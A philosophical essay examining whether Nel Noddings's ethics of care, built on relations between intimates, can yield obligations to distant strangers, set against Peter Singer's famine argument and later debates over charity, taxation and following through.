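# Can care ethics extend from intimates to distant strangers?

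## What is care ethics, and why does it start with people who know each other?

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that treat caring relations and attention to particular people's needs as the starting point of morality. It dates from the early 1980s, when two Americans, the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher of education Nel Noddings, separately argued that moral theorists had built their theories entirely around impartial principles and left out most of what happens when one person looks after another. Philosophers have since applied care ethics to medicine, schooling, public policy and relations between states, but its model cases are still relationships between people who know each other, such as a parent and child, a teacher and pupil, or a nurse and patient. Its own defenders disagree about whether a theory built on such cases can tell people how to treat strangers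 they will never meet.

Gilligan had studied at Harvard under Lawrence Kohlberg, who measured moral development by how far a person's reasoning had moved towards universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys on his scale, and Gilligan thought the scale was at fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, she illustrated this with two children, "Jake" and "Amy", who answered Kohlberg's question of whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake treats the question rather like a sum, reasoning that life outranks property and so Heinz should steal. Amy disagrees, because Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with a new problem, and she expects the druggist to help once someone has explained the situation to him. Gilligan took Amy's answer as a different and equally legitimate way of reasoning. She found that men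 used it too, but that it would have been nearly absent from her studies without the women.

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) criticised principles themselves. She argued that every principle comes with exceptions, and that people who hold a principle dear can easily come to despise those who don't. Her main philosophical target was universalisability, the requirement that if one person ought to do something in certain conditions, then anyone else in sufficiently similar conditions ought to do it too. She thought conditions are rarely similar enough, since so much depends on what the people involved are going through. To make two cases look alike, a theorist has to remove details, and those details are often what made the case hard.

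This objection is weaker than it looks. Michael Slote, a care ethicist of a different kind from Noddings, points out in *Caring versus the Philosophers* (1999) that a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total happiness, also has to attend to people's differing needs. He adds that many followers of Kant now make room for the same sensitivity. So sensitivity to detail can't be all that sets care ethics apart. Noddings's starting point seems distinctive, though. She begins with an encounter between two people, before either has made a moral judgement, and asks what has to happen between them for it to count as caring.

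### The caring relation, step by step

Noddings at first called the two parties the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", and later simply the carer and the cared-for. In a mature relationship, people swap these roles from one encounter to the next. Noddings gives the plainest account of how the roles fit together in a later essay, *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, where A is the carer and B the cared-for. To take an example from the 1984 book, A could be a teacher who loves mathematics, and B a pupil who is doing badly and tells her that he hates it.

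The first step is attention, which Noddings originally called "engrossment". A tries to find out what B is going through, putting her own projects aside and quietening her own values until she has heard him. Noddings insists that this means receiving the other person, not imagining oneself in his place. If the teacher attends to the boy, she asks how it would feel to hate mathematics and tries to see it as he does, as bleak, jumbled, frightening and very boring. If she instead thinks, as she naturally might, that he would be fine if only he came to love the subject as she does, she has projected herself onto him and made him something to study and manipulate, however kindly she means it.

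A then undergoes motivational displacement, in which her energy shifts from her own projects to B's needs. The teacher no longer aims to win the boy over to mathematics. She wants him to find a reason he can accept for learning what the school requires, or else to reject it honestly. She keeps her own judgement, and Noddings allows that a carer may direct her energy towards the other person without directing it towards his particular ends.

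Then A acts. The teacher puts away the rewards and dazzling demonstrations, and the two of them struggle through the material together. No rule fixes what a carer should do, and Noddings treats rule-bound help as a sign that the helper mostly wants credit for caring. Sometimes the caring thing is to hold back, as when a mother decides not to pursue a grown son who has left home in anger. A also can't always give B what he asks for, since she may lack the means or disapprove of his plan. She then tries to respond in a way that maintains their relation.

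In the last step, B completes the caring relation by acknowledging A's effort. Noddings's original story ends with teacher and pupil still struggling, but a student in her later essay could supply the ending. He gets on happily with his work and never mentions it to his teacher, but she sees the effect and is encouraged by it. B doesn't have to thank A. An infant can respond by smiling and wriggling, and a patient by sighing with relief. But if B doesn't acknowledge A's effort in any way, Noddings holds, there is no caring relation, although A may still deserve credit for trying.

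In 1984 she put the same analysis as a definition. (W, X) is a caring relation if and only if:

(i) W cares for X, and

(ii) X recognises that W cares for X.

Condition (i) covers everything on the carer's side, from attention to action, and (ii) covers completion. "Recognises" means that X receives the caring honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. Noddings does not also require W to know that X knows. Two friends who care for each other satisfy the definition in both directions.

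Condition (ii) is contentious because it makes my caring depend on whether you perceive it. Noddings accepts the awkward result that if X is paranoid and can't perceive that anyone cares for him, the relation is not one of caring, even if W has done everything right. She compares caring to teaching, which we can reasonably regard as incomplete until someone has learned something. A critic might reply that care comes in degrees and that unnoticed care is still care. Noddings comes closer to this view when she calls such caring "partly actualized", but she keeps the condition.

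### Natural and ethical caring

The definition doesn't require A to be fond of B. Noddings separates natural caring, which comes from love or inclination, from ethical caring, which people have to summon when inclination fails. When a baby cries in the night, his mother may find it hard to get out of bed, but she doesn't have to persuade herself that she should. She wants to do what she ought to do. Noddings doesn't count this as moral behaviour, since other animals look after their young too.

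Ethical caring begins with a conflict. When someone asks for attention at a bad moment, or the carer dislikes the person asking, she feels a faint "I must" and, almost at once, resistance. According to Noddings, the carer can overcome this resistance by drawing on memories of her own best moments of giving and receiving care, and on the picture of herself as a carer that she has built from them. Noddings calls this picture the ethical ideal. The carer may accept the "I must" or reject it, for example by sliding from "I must do something" to "Something must be done", which removes her from the people who might do it.

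Kant tied morality to acts done from duty rather than love. Noddings accepts this distinction but doesn't rank duty higher. She argues that a person who cares from commitment, which she calls ethical caring, is trying to reach or restore the attitude she would have had naturally. Ethical caring therefore depends on natural caring and can't be superior to it. The obligation to care comes from the value people place on caring relations, which they learn by living in them. Noddings also uses this to answer the charge of relativism. Two people in similar situations may rightly act differently, but both are trying to maintain a caring relation.

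Ethical caring takes the theory well beyond the family. Even a disagreeable colleague or a stranger who knocks at the door has a claim to it. But Noddings grounds it in an innate impulse to act for "the present other", and her examples of that impulse, a crying baby and a person asking a favour, both involve someone near enough to be heard.

### Care as a relation and care as a virtue

Care ethicists disagree about what sort of thing care is. For Slote, it is a motive or attitude of the carer, and an observer can judge her actions by it. He distinguishes intense personal caring for people one knows from "humanitarian" caring for people one knows only as members of some group. He thinks a good person has both, and neither dwarfs the other. She keeps this balance without consulting a rule, just as a mother who loves her two children equally doesn't need a formula to divide her attention between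 them. But on Slote's theory, an action is wrong if it doesn't show this balance.

In her reply, *Two Concepts of Caring*, Noddings (1999) had no objection to people calling parents and doctors caring, but she denied that care ethics should start with this virtue. She pointed to schools where pupils complain that nobody cares, while their teachers, when someone talks to them, turn out to care deeply. The teachers have the virtue, yet something has gone badly wrong. "We cannot just say, 'Well, we cared,'" she wrote. She and Slote both accept that a relation can break down without any fault in the carer. But Slote thinks it odd to give moral credit to the people who receive care, while Noddings thinks their contribution may be central to the theory, since how good one person can be depends in part on how others respond to her.

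The dispute matters a good deal for strangers. Slote treats caring as a motive, so a woman can care for someone who will never hear of her. Noddings treats it as a relation that requires the recipient's response, so on her view the same woman with the same feelings has only attempted to care, though perhaps admirably. Slote's definition reaches further because it leaves out that response, but the response is also the most direct check on a well-meaning carer who has misjudged what somebody needs. Noddings includes it, and so has much more trouble extending care to distant strangers.

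The political theorist Joan Tronto and Noddings use "caring about" in different senses. Tronto treats care mainly as a practice, and in Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* she recalls how she and Berenice Fisher divided it into four phases. The first, "caring about", is noticing a need. "Taking care of" is assuming responsibility for it, "care-giving" is the hands-on work, and "care-receiving" is the response of the person cared for. Suppose a daughter notices that her father has stopped eating properly. In Tronto's sense she already cares about him, and she will go on to the other phases if she arranges his meals, cooks them and watches how he gets on. Noddings uses "caring-about" to mean concern for people one does not meet, which one usually acts on through others, for instance by giving to a charity. The daughter's noticing is not caring-about in that sense, because she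 sees her father in person. Noddings calls what the daughter does with him "caring-for".

### Singer's drowning child

Some years before Gilligan or Noddings published on care, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made the argument that defenders of a theory of close relations most need to answer. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. His argument runs as follows.

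1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief funds, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes that they buy to look well dressed, has no comparable importance.

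So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to. Singer denies that such giving is charity in the usual sense, where we praise the donor but think no worse of people who don't give.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Singer illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A man walking past ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. Singer's case for helping the refugees needs only a weaker version of the premise, on which people must prevent something *very* bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Neither version refers to how far away the victim is or how many others could help. Singer observes that the man at the pond is no less obliged to go in because other people are standing around doing nothing. He grants that physical nearness may make us more likely to help, but denies that this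 shows we ought to help the nearer person first. He also grants that people can sometimes judge a neighbour's needs better than a foreigner's. That would be a practical reason to start at home, but he thinks that modern communications and trained relief workers have mostly removed it.

Singer says that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality or universalisability cannot discount a person merely for being far away. Noddings rejects universalisability outright, so she can resist this argument, but that gives her no reason to treat distance as morally relevant. She also presumably wants the man to go into the pond, and her analysis fits that case well because the child is in front of him, the child's distress reaches him directly, and the child can respond. A refugee in Bengal may be in just as much danger, but none of these conditions holds between the refugee and a donor in London.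 Singer would say that such differences explain why people help the child and ignore the refugee, but do not justify it.

In 1984, Noddings let the differences between intimates and distant strangers limit her duties, and denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa. Slote later argued that these differences matter morally because they affect empathy. Neither view obviously explains what a carer can owe to a child she knows only by report, if morality begins in a relation where one person attends and the other responds.

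## Why did Noddings say we cannot care for distant strangers?

In a single sentence of *Caring*, Noddings denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa. Her reason was that they could not complete her caring "unless I abandon the caring to which I am obligated", though she added that she might still choose to do something "in the direction of caring". *Starving Children in Africa* (Cassidy, 2005), an essay on whether people in rich countries should give to people in poor ones, introduces her sentence as the claim that "we are not obliged to care for starving children in Africa". The change from Noddings's "I" to "we" makes little difference, since the surrounding passage is about everyone's obligations. But a reader who doesn't know her reason could easily think that distant children don't count for her, when she is asking what a person can do for them without deserting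 somebody else.

### Circles, chains and the stranger at the door

Noddings pictures each of us at the centre of concentric circles of caring. The innermost circle holds the people we love. We usually care for them without effort, though when we are tired and a friend has behaved abominably, we may have to remind ourselves that he is a friend. Further out are colleagues and others for whom we have some personal regard. How we treat them depends on our feelings, their expectations and what the situation requires, and ordinary good manners are mostly enough. Noddings values manners because they save time and energy, but she doesn't think they connect people with each other.

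The carer has not met the people beyond the circles, but what Noddings calls "chains" link some of them to people the carer already cares for. For example, she is ready to love the young man who will marry her daughter, for her daughter's sake. The link to her future pupils is more formal, because they will stand in the same relation to her as the pupils she has now. She doesn't care for any of these people yet, but she is "prepared to care" when they come.

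Noddings doesn't say where a chain ends, but she expects to meet the people in both of her examples, and her readiness is useful because they will arrive. A longer chain, running through the parents of the daughter's husband and then their neighbours, would presumably reach a starving child eventually, but it need not make her any likelier to meet him.

Noddings thinks a stranger at the door has "an enormous claim" on the carer, even though no chain of relationships connects them. This is because the carer doesn't know where he fits, what he has a right to ask or what he will need. She can't deal with him by a rule, as she might with a colleague, so she has to receive him as an individual. Noddings admits that the caring person "dreads the proximate stranger", and would rather the stray cat had not come to the back door, or the stray teenager to the front. In John Steinbeck's *The Red Pony*,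 Carl Tiflin feels a strong "I must" but still turns old Mr Gitano away. In a poem by Robert Frost, a farmer's wife takes in a hired man, though she says he is no more to them than a worn-out hound that once came out of the woods.

Ignorance of what someone needs seems a weak reason for owing him so much, since the carer knows even less about the child in Africa. Noddings suggests a better reason when she describes the proximate other as "the one who addresses me, under whose gaze I fall". The man at the door has asked for something, and the carer can't avoid answering him, because even shutting the door is an answer. She has to hear him before she decides, but she needn't give him what he wants. If he is selling his religion, which is one of Noddings's examples, she can presumably decline it.

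A proximate stranger doesn't strictly have to be at the door, either. Noddings describes a Mr Smith who pays for his mother's nursing home, and says we would doubt that he cares if he never visited, wrote or telephoned. This implies that a letter or a call could be part of caring, and she says that acts at a distance can "bear the signs of presence". So if a refugee in Bengal wrote to a carer by name and asked for help, he would seem to be a proximate stranger too. But the starving children in Noddings's sentence have not written to her, and she has only heard about them.

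### Two conditions on obligation

Noddings gives two conditions that govern what a carer owes to someone:

(a) she is in a present relation with the other person, or could be; and

(b) the relation could grow, with the other person responding more fully and perhaps in time caring for her in return.

Condition (a) determines whether the carer has an obligation, and (b) determines the priority of her obligations. Where a relation exists, or someone has addressed her, Noddings uses Kant's term and calls the obligation categorical, meaning that it holds whatever the carer wants. Where no relation exists yet, and no circle or chain leads to one, the obligation is more like a hypothetical imperative, in that she must respond if she wishes, or is able, to enter into a relation.

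Noddings uses abortion as an example. An early embryo can't respond to anyone, and she thinks no one has a firm obligation to it unless its parents' love has already given it a place in the family. As the fetus develops, it comes closer to being able to respond, and the obligation grows until she is utterly convinced that she must care for it. It matters for strangers that she thinks an adult is bound to a newborn by "not only the child's capability to respond but also the encounter".

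Condition (b) would not exclude a starving child, since Noddings calls a child's potential for increased response "enormous", surely greater than that of, say, a dying uncle. But she also weights (b) by how imminent the response is, and a child thousands of miles away isn't about to respond to her. Condition (a) is harder to apply. Taken literally, it covers everybody, because Noddings says that our common humanity puts us "already and perpetually in potential relation" with one another. She concludes that we can't escape an obligation just by refusing to enter a relation. To limit (a), she asks whether the other person could complete the caring, and her claim about the starving children depends on the answer.

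### The argument, premise by premise

Shortly before that claim, Noddings says that nobody can care for everyone and that people who try end up only talking about it. This is hard to deny, but it proves little about famine. A lifeguard can't rescue every swimmer in the world, but that doesn't mean he may ignore someone drowning off the next beach. Her fuller argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A person's obligations come from the value she places on caring relations.
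2. A caring relation exists only if the cared-for completes it.
3. So she has no obligation to care for someone who can't complete the relation.
4. The starving children can't complete a relation with her unless she abandons people for whom she already has an obligation to care.
5. She may not abandon those people.
6. So she has no obligation to care for the starving children.

A utilitarian like Singer would reject (1), since he begins from the badness of suffering, regardless of how people are related. But (1) is also less restrictive than Noddings needs. If a woman values caring relations, she has some reason to value the relation between a hungry mother and her baby in Cambodia, which famine may end. Noddings moves from valuing such relations in general to being bound by her own, and in 1984 she gives no argument for that step.

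Premise (2) is the completion condition from Noddings's definition of caring. Even if we grant (2), (3) doesn't clearly follow, because a condition for caring to succeed need not be a condition for being obligated to care. Noddings herself describes someone too paranoid to perceive that anyone cares for him. If he were a patient on a ward, (3) would imply that his nurse had no obligation to care for him. Noddings could reply that he might recover. But if a mere chance of recovery is enough, completion is nearly always possible, and it may be possible for the starving child too.

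The ban on abandoning people in (5) sounds undeniable when those people are one's own small children. But Noddings doesn't always put the inner circle first. She imagines a Ms. A whose father and aunt are racists, and whose black classmate Jim has talked of going to the barricades. Ms. A says that if it came to fighting she would stand with her family, though she would aim at someone other than Jim. When a philosopher asks what she would do if her family attacked Jim without warning, she says she would defend him, but insists that they would never do such a thing. Noddings comments that when two people a carer cares for are at war, she must attend first to the one under threat. So danger can matter more than closeness, at least among people the carer knows. A starving child is in at least as much danger as Jim, and the main difference is that Ms. A has never met the child.

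### What "no completion" could mean

Premise (4) is ambiguous. Noddings may mean that the distant child makes no response, that he responds but the carer never learns of it, or that the carer could receive his response only by leaving people who depend on her.

The child usually does respond. A hungry baby stops crying when someone feeds him, whoever paid for the milk. Noddings might object that he is responding to the aid worker and knows nothing of the donor, and her definition does require him to recognise that the donor cares for him. Most giving to relief funds fits this description because charities pool the money. But a donor could change that by writing to the child's family, so completion isn't impossible.

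The text gives more support to the reading that the carer has to receive the response. Noddings says that the obligation holds if there are "no objective conditions that prevent our receiving this response", and in 1984 distance did prevent most donors from seeing what became of their money. But this reading fits badly with her definition of a caring relation, which doesn't require the carer to know that her caring has been received. It also gives the wrong answer in ordinary emergencies. Suppose a driver finds an unconscious man by the road and knows that an ambulance will take him away before he wakes. She can expect no response from him, then or later, but nobody would excuse her for driving on.

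The remaining reading is that completion would require too great a sacrifice, which is what Noddings's "unless" means. She could go to the children, feed them and see them respond, but only by leaving her family and pupils. She says elsewhere that turning caring-about into caring-for requires bringing the other person into proximity, as a teacher who worries about failure in mathematics must take on an actual struggling pupil. With a famine on another continent, that means moving there or bringing the children home. Of the three readings, only this one supports (4) as she wrote it, and it is convincing for a parent of young children.

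The argument supports much less than the sentence seems to claim. Noddings has shown that some people have prior duties that conflict with caring for a distant stranger, not that such care is impossible. A retired nurse with no family at home may have no such conflict, and a parent can send money, at least up to a fairly large sum, without abandoning anyone. At most, the argument excuses a carer from looking after the children in person. It doesn't support Noddings's further remark that she has no obligation to do anything else in the direction of caring.

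### Five dollars for Cambodia

Early in *Caring*, Noddings uses "caring about" quite favourably to mean a readiness to try to care for whoever one meets, and she thinks a person can care about everyone in that sense. She also leaves open whether students who protest on behalf of black South Africans or the boat people of Indochina really care for them. She thinks that depends on what motivates the protest and on how the caring could reach the people concerned.

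Noddings is scathing about charity. She writes that she can care about the starving children of Cambodia by sending five dollars to hunger relief and feeling "somewhat satisfied", without knowing whether the money bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac. She calls this too easy and "a poor second-cousin to caring". She allows that people should perhaps do it occasionally, in the hope of helping others who are caring for someone directly, but she objects to their mistaking it for caring-for.

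The ease of giving seems a poor reason not to require it. Singer would say that if five dollars costs the donor nothing important, she has less excuse for keeping it. The worry about the Cadillac doesn't settle much either, since she could find out which agencies deliver food. Noddings has a better argument, which is that help can go wrong when nobody attends to how the recipients respond. She describes paying a needy family's back rent and buying their food, cheerfully and in person, and perhaps stifling a wish for independence that they had hardly felt themselves. At least she is there to notice. Someone giving to distant strangers has to rely on an agency, and Noddings distrusts agencies. Their founders may begin with real concern, but then they have to make rules, their attention drifts from the people to "the problem", and their staff can end up satisfying the rules while barely noticing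 whom they serve. These are good reasons to give carefully and to ask what happened afterwards, but they don't show that someone who gives nothing has done no wrong.

Noddings admitted that her ethic "begins to look a bit mean" beside ethics of universal love or universal justice. She answered that universal love is an illusion, and that a carer may widen her circles as long as this doesn't badly damage the caring she already does. If she retreats to avoid the call to care, she diminishes her ethical ideal. But Noddings also says that thoughtful people may deliberately restrict their contacts to keep their caring genuine, and it isn't easy to tell, even in one's own case, when this has become avoidance. Someone who lives in a comfortable suburb may also encounter so few strangers that she never has to avoid any.

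### The 1990 symposium

In 1990 the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* published three critical essays on *Caring*, together with Noddings's reply. Claudia Card (1990), in *Caring and Evil*, argued that Noddings could not give an adequate account of ethical relationships between strangers. If Card is right, an ethic of caring doesn't tell a carer how to treat most people in the world, since nearly all of them are strangers to her. Noddings had offered caring as an alternative to theories that make justice basic, but many philosophers would rely on justice to regulate dealings between strangers.

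The 1984 book contains a little guidance about absent people. Noddings accepts "I love everyone" if it means only that the speaker would not harm anyone without just cause. In another passage, a boy asks his mother what would be wrong with stealing a present for her from a big chain store. She answers that the store managers would take the blame and the neighbours would pay higher prices. Noddings evidently thinks the boy can wrong these people even though he may never meet most of them. Yet the principle the mother goes on to explain concerns "each one who comes under our gaze", and most of the store's customers never will. Card's charge therefore has some force even where Noddings gives a sensible answer, because it is unclear whether her theory supports that answer. As for helping strangers, rather than not harming them, Noddings suggests only giving five dollars occasionally.

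The other critics worried more about the carer. Noddings had denied that her ethic was one of *agape*, the Christian ideal of selfless love. In an abstract reproduced on the online archive PhilArchive, Sarah Lucia Hoagland argued that it was, and that an analysis in which caring runs in one direction reinforces oppressive institutions. Barbara Houston wrote on caring and exploitation, and Card also warned that Noddings risked praising relationships in which carers suffer serious abuse.

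Noddings would find it difficult to meet both these objections and Card's point about strangers. If she gave carers obligations to everyone in need, she would add to the burden that worried Hoagland and Houston. The limit she set in 1984 protects carers from endless demands, but partly by excluding the starving children from their obligations.

In *A Response* (1990), Noddings concentrated on the charges of one-way caring and exploitation. She said that caring is an attribute of relations, not an individual virtue that makes continuous demands on one party. She also called her ethic liberating, because everyone, not only women, is expected to act as a carer. She dealt with strangers more briefly, among technical problems that Card had raised. There she discussed how chains extend caring and gave a "constructivist" interpretation of formal relations, which presumably means that people make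 such relations rather than simply find them. If so, a donor could make one with a refugee, much as a teacher has one with pupils she hasn't met. But this would show only that the donor can make such a relation, whereas Card's complaint was about what people owe.

The expectation that everyone should care is more promising. If all people cared for those around them, and their circles overlapped, every child would have someone to care for them. In a famine, though, many starving children already have mothers who care for them but have nothing to feed them. The food has to come from outside the circle, often from people who will never see the children eat it. By 1999 Noddings had decided that she had been wrong to give caring-about so little attention.

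## What did Noddings later ask of us towards people we never meet?

Noddings quoted her old passage about the five dollars for Cambodia and corrected it in *Two Concepts of Caring*, her 1999 reply to Slote. She still thought caring-about could turn into political self-righteousness and ranked it below caring-for, but she now allowed that it "may be the foundation of justice". She said that someone who has acquired the attitude of care will want to do something for anyone who is suffering, and that caring-about is often the only form of care such a person can offer.

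Noddings had been moving this way since the *Hypatia* symposium. Hamington, reviewing her 2002 book *Starting at home*, quotes her 1990 reply to Card and the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who had both suggested that an adequate ethic must combine justice with care. Noddings answered that they might be right and she wanted to think it through. In the book she concluded that justice depends on caring-about, which depends on caring-for.

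This is mainly a claim about how people learn. A child learns what it is to be cared for, then begins to care for the people around her, and eventually comes to care about people she can't care for directly. Noddings therefore starts her social theory with an ideal home and works outwards, whereas Plato started with an ideal state. She is probably right about how many people acquire a sense of justice, but how they acquire it doesn't determine or limit what justice requires. She also acknowledges that many homes are far from caring, and presumably some people who grew up in them care a great deal about justice.

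In *The Maternal Factor* (2010), Noddings suggests that natural caring, and later ethical caring, grew out of an instinct that evolved because early mothers had to "read" their babies' needs to keep them alive. According to 石 (2011), in a Chinese-language review of the book, Noddings thinks natural caring is easy enough face to face, but that across a whole society people also need ethical caring and an idea of justice, for example to secure public resources for long-term care. 石 treats this as a revision, because Noddings had not previously accepted justice as a central concept of her ethics. The theory is unfinished, and her publisher, the University of California Press, calls it a "preliminary sketch" of a care-driven concept of justice.

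### Caring-about as a means

Noddings values caring-about because it can help create the conditions in which caring-for flourishes. This resolves much of the difficulty that starving children posed for her account in 1984. Suppose a donor pays for food that a relief worker gives to a hungry child. The donor has no caring relation with the child, who has never heard of her. But the worker can attend to the child and act, and the child can recognise that the worker cares for him, so theirs can be a caring relation under Noddings's definition. The donor doesn't need the child to respond to her, because her caring-about succeeds if it helps the worker care for him.

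W need not be a relief worker either. In a famine, W is often the child's mother, who already cares for him but has nothing to give him. D's money may keep that relation from ending, though it doesn't create it. On the 1984 theory, it was hard to see why D should be involved. Now she has a reason, because she values caring relations and can help preserve this one without leaving her own family.

Noddings is stricter in *Starting at Home*. In a passage that appears in *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, an online introduction to her work, she writes that people who care about others in the justice sense must remember that their aim is for caring actually to occur. A donor who helped set up a clinic still has more to do if the nurses ignore the patients.

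### The duty to follow through

Noddings calls this the carer's responsibility to follow through, and says that she emphasises it more than Slote does. Her example of someone who doesn't follow through is Mrs Jellyby, in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*, who devotes herself to a settlement in Africa while her own children tumble down the stairs. Noddings says that the Mrs Jellybys of the world can't see the misery or joy in front of them, but she finds it even more shocking that their caring-about never results in caring-for. The distant people they mean to help end up more miserable, because they now also have good reason to resent their helpers.

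She also worries about people who care only for their own. Their caring can become "pathological", she says, and the people who receive it may grow selfish and insensitive. This is a reason to look beyond the family, but an odd one, since it concerns harm to the people inside the circle. A father might avoid spoiling his children by sending them to help at the local animal shelter, which would do nothing for distant strangers.

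Following through is difficult. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings lists some ways a gift can go wrong. The charity may spend too much on administration, or bandits may steal the food. Someone may have exaggerated the need for food when the recipients needed something else more urgently. A donor can check administrative spending in published accounts, but she can't find out whether the recipients needed something else more without hearing from them, at least indirectly.

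Noddings (2008), in *Caring and Peace Education*, explains why their testimony matters. She distinguishes needs that people express from needs that others infer for them. Citing the economist Joseph Stiglitz, she says that well-meaning representatives of rich nations may infer that a poor country needs a large dam, clothing factories or even democracy, when its citizens would have asked for something quite different. She proposes dialogue, in which either side may change its mind. This seems right for dams, but dialogue matters less in a famine, where a relief worker can safely infer that people need to eat, though she may still have to ask them what they can cook.

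Noddings doesn't say how much checking a donor must do, and a woman who supports ten charities could spend all her evenings on it. The responsibility would also have a perverse result if it fell only on people who have begun to help, because the easiest way to satisfy it would be never to begin. Noddings can avoid this by pointing to the impulse a carer has, before she starts to help, to do something for people who are suffering. If she suppresses that impulse, she damages her picture of herself as a carer, much as she would by turning away the stranger at the door.

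The duty is not a rule, however. Some critics told Noddings that her theory rests on a principle, "always act so as to establish, maintain or enhance caring relations". She replied that this describes what carers do, but that when someone addresses a carer, she acts from inclination or by reflecting on her ideal, without consulting the principle. Noddings's refusal to lay down rules becomes important when somebody proposes a figure.

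### The 1% standard and the dog's operation

The figure came from Singer. In a 2002 book, he wrote that people in affluent societies should give at least 1% of their income to relieve the worst poverty, and that those who don't are doing something seriously wrong. This minimum is far less than his 1972 argument demands. A household with an income of $60,000 would owe $600 a year.

Noddings rejects even the 1% standard. She says that people's lives are too varied and unpredictable for anyone to condemn those who fail to meet an arbitrary universal standard. She makes the same point about Kant's absolute rules. Carers oppose most lying and stealing, but sometimes a lie is more caring than the truth, and most people would steal food if their children were starving. A family may suddenly face a child's medical treatment, a parent's move into assisted living or a rise in college fees. Even a family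 that can spare 1% has to decide who gets it. Noddings mentions starving children in Darfur and Haiti, young women forced into prostitution in Cambodia, and children with asthma in American inner cities, and asks how she is supposed to choose.

Noddings's hardest example is a family dog that needs an operation costing hundreds of dollars. She grants that this money might save a child's life in Africa. But she says the situations are not comparable, because the owner can reply that this is *her* dog and that she took responsibility for it when she brought it home.

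The reply has some force. People who take in a dependent animal do acquire a special obligation to it, and an owner who let her dog die in pain to meet a donation percentage would have failed it. But the example supports less than Noddings wants. On an income of $60,000, many families could pay for the operation and still donate $600 over the year, perhaps by giving up part of a holiday, which would break no such obligation. If a family really can't afford both, Singer could add an exemption for hardship and keep the standard for everybody else.

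Noddings's comparison with lying also seems to count against her. If carers can be "against most lying" while allowing exceptions, they can also be against most refusals to give, and still listen sympathetically to the family with the sick dog. Noddings says that before judging people who give nothing, we need to know what they are going through. That is fair, but sometimes we do know. We can criticise a rich man who gives nothing, and who has no dependants or particular troubles, without relying on a universal formula.

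Noddings says that Singer's "spirit of sharing" fits well with caring, but she proposes that rich nations, rather than individuals, carry the duty to help. One collective would respond to another, and citizens would pay through their taxes. She thinks many people would willingly accept an extra 1% in tax for this.

She sees that this may look inconsistent, since people who would accept the tax could instead pledge the same sum to a good charity. She answers that governments don't face the sudden emergencies that families do, and so can make steadier commitments. That is true, but the household with the sick dog still has to pay the tax in the year of the operation. A tax can allow for this better than her answer suggests, since legislators can exempt low incomes or let people deduct medical costs. It also spreads the burden across everyone who can pay, and spares each family from choosing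 between Haiti and Darfur.

Another of Noddings's reasons for acting through nations has more to do with care. Nations can help set up circles of care around the world, and people inside those circles can identify needs accurately. The aim is to turn caring-about into "something close to caring-for", not to take over another country's problems. A single donor can't do this with $600. But Noddings says little about how a nation would do it, which she calls a major unsolved problem for ethicists and political theorists.

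### The pile of appeals

She also has a psychological reason for wanting to relieve individuals. Noddings (2010) says in *Complexity in Caring and Empathy* that attempts to care at a distance often fail at motivational displacement, the step where the carer already feels for the other person and her energy should shift towards his needs.

Noddings describes looking at a pile of repeated requests from charities, local services, universities and animal welfare groups. She feels for the people suffering and doesn't look away, but she can't respond to every request again. She would pray if she were religious. She might vote only for candidates committed to global welfare, but she has already done that. If she stretches to help one more sufferer, she must neglect the next in line. She soon reaches "a position of helplessness", and if it goes on long enough she may suffer what she calls empathic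 exhaustion.

In *Global Caring*, Noddings quotes the American writer Anne Morrow Lindbergh, who observed in 1955 that the world now links us with more people than our hearts can hold, whereas our grandmothers could act on most of their sympathies within a small circle. Noddings also cites research in which college students who had taken a course on social justice showed less concern about it than students who hadn't. She thinks the size of the problems overwhelmed them. But she mentions another explanation, that studying poverty made them fear for their own economic futures, and gives no evidence for preferring hers. Noddings hopes to enlarge people's concern through education, so the finding is awkward for her under either explanation.

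The account is plausible as a description of how people feel, but weaker as an excuse. When Noddings helps one person, that person is better off and the next in line is no worse off. So "I can't help them all" is a reason to limit how many people she helps, but it doesn't justify helping no one. The woman with the pile has used her vote, and her "(again)" implies that she has given before. The excuse is therefore available to someone who, like her, has already done a fair amount, but not to a neighbour who has thrown the same letters away unopened every year.

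Noddings might answer that the limit she describes applies to caring, not to giving. A carer's energy can't flow towards a thousand people at once, so any later cheques she writes come from something other than motivational displacement. But Noddings has never thought that people should act only when they feel moved to. Ethical caring exists for the times when they don't, and a standing order to a relief agency seems a sensible way to act on a commitment without having to feel it afresh every month.

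### When the nation does nothing

Noddings says that nations have the capacity to join in circles of care "if they will use it", and that the United States gives a smaller share of its income than most affluent nations. Suppose a country gives nothing, and one of its citizens has voted for candidates who favour aid, but they lost. She would gladly pay a 1% tax, and in the meantime she spends the money on clothes. Has she done anything wrong?

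If the duty belongs only to the nation, it is hard to say that a citizen who keeps her money has done wrong. Yet Noddings's argument about stability shows only that a tax would work better than private gifts. It gives the citizen no reason to keep the money while there is no tax. A town ought to have a fire brigade, but if it doesn't, a man with a hose can't let his neighbour's house burn because firefighting is a collective responsibility. In 1984 Noddings warned against sliding from "I must do something" to "Something must be done". The citizen seems to have done this by leaving the duty to her government.

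Noddings's best reply would start from the duty to follow through. She could say that a carer who passes a responsibility to her nation must check whether the nation meets it, just as a donor must check on a charity. If it doesn't, one vote is not enough, and the carer should press her representatives, join a campaign or give directly until the government acts. Political work may be the better choice for some people, since a change in national policy could move far more money than any household has. But a carer who does none of these things, and has no emergency of her own, has not followed through.

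Noddings could add that whether someone has failed in a duty is a different question from whether others may condemn them. She says carers do not censure people who fail to give the 1%, because outsiders don't know what those people face at home. But the citizen does know what she faces, and can judge herself without a universal law. This fits an ethics that begins with a first-person "I must".

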